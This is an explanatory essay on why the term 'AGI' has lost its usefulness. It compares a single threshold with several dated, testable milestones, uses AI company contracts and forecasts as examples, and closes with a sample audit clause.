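Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks AGI stopped being a useful term as early as 2022. She compares it to a cloud, which looks like a single object only from a distance. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, people used it to distinguish a hoped-for general machine from programs that did one thing, such as detecting credit card fraud. All versions of the general machine were so far away that the differences between them hardly mattered.

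"AGI" was a clear enough term when the technology was far off, but AI is now advanced enough that the differences between definitions matter. Because its abilities are uneven, AI can meet one definition years before another, and people who use the term may be talking about completely different machines. Toner prefers to name the specific development that is expected to change the world and explain why it would. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which could speed up AI progress enormously, and AI as adaptable as people, which could cause lasting job losses.

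The best argument for keeping a single threshold is that plans often need one. The age of majority is arbitrary, since some 17-year-olds are more mature than some 20-year-olds, but a single birthday lets schools, banks and courts coordinate. A single definition of AGI could do the same for a government that wanted to change its tax, welfare and safety rules together. It would also stop companies from choosing whichever milestone made them look best at the time.

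But a birthday is easy to check, and its consequences can sensibly begin on the same day, whereas the effects of AI probably won't all begin at once. If a government released money for retraining only once AI could do 90% of all work, translators might wait years for help because robots still couldn't repair roofs. The October 2025 agreement had a similar fault because it made revenue, exclusivity and research secrets all depend on one verdict, which gave both companies more to dispute.

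Several dated milestones would let each consequence depend on the ability relevant to it. They would also show early on if a forecast was off track. For example, a forecaster who expected AI to pass half of a set of freelance projects by 2028 would see that progress was slower than expected if it passed only a fifth. However, the parties would have to negotiate and test every milestone separately.

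A target date doesn't help anyone judge a claim unless the target is defined. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but The Decoder reports that Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would "define what that means" at that point. As with the Microsoft agreement, the developer would decide whether it had met its own goal.

The April 2026 amendment is the best practical evidence against a single threshold. Two companies with excellent lawyers and a strong interest in a workable test chose calendar dates instead. Dates are cheap to verify, but they take no account of what the technology can do. A contract that needs to respond to AI's abilities could use milestones like these:

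> "On 31 December each year, the auditor will report separately on two questions. (a) Does a system on general sale pass at least half of a private set of freelance projects, as judged by human graders? (b) Did AI systems do at least a tenth of the listed office work that year, measured by the hours people would have needed to do it in 2025? Each answer has only the consequence that Annex C gives for it."

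The word "AGI" doesn't appear in the clause, so the parties can go on disagreeing about what it means.
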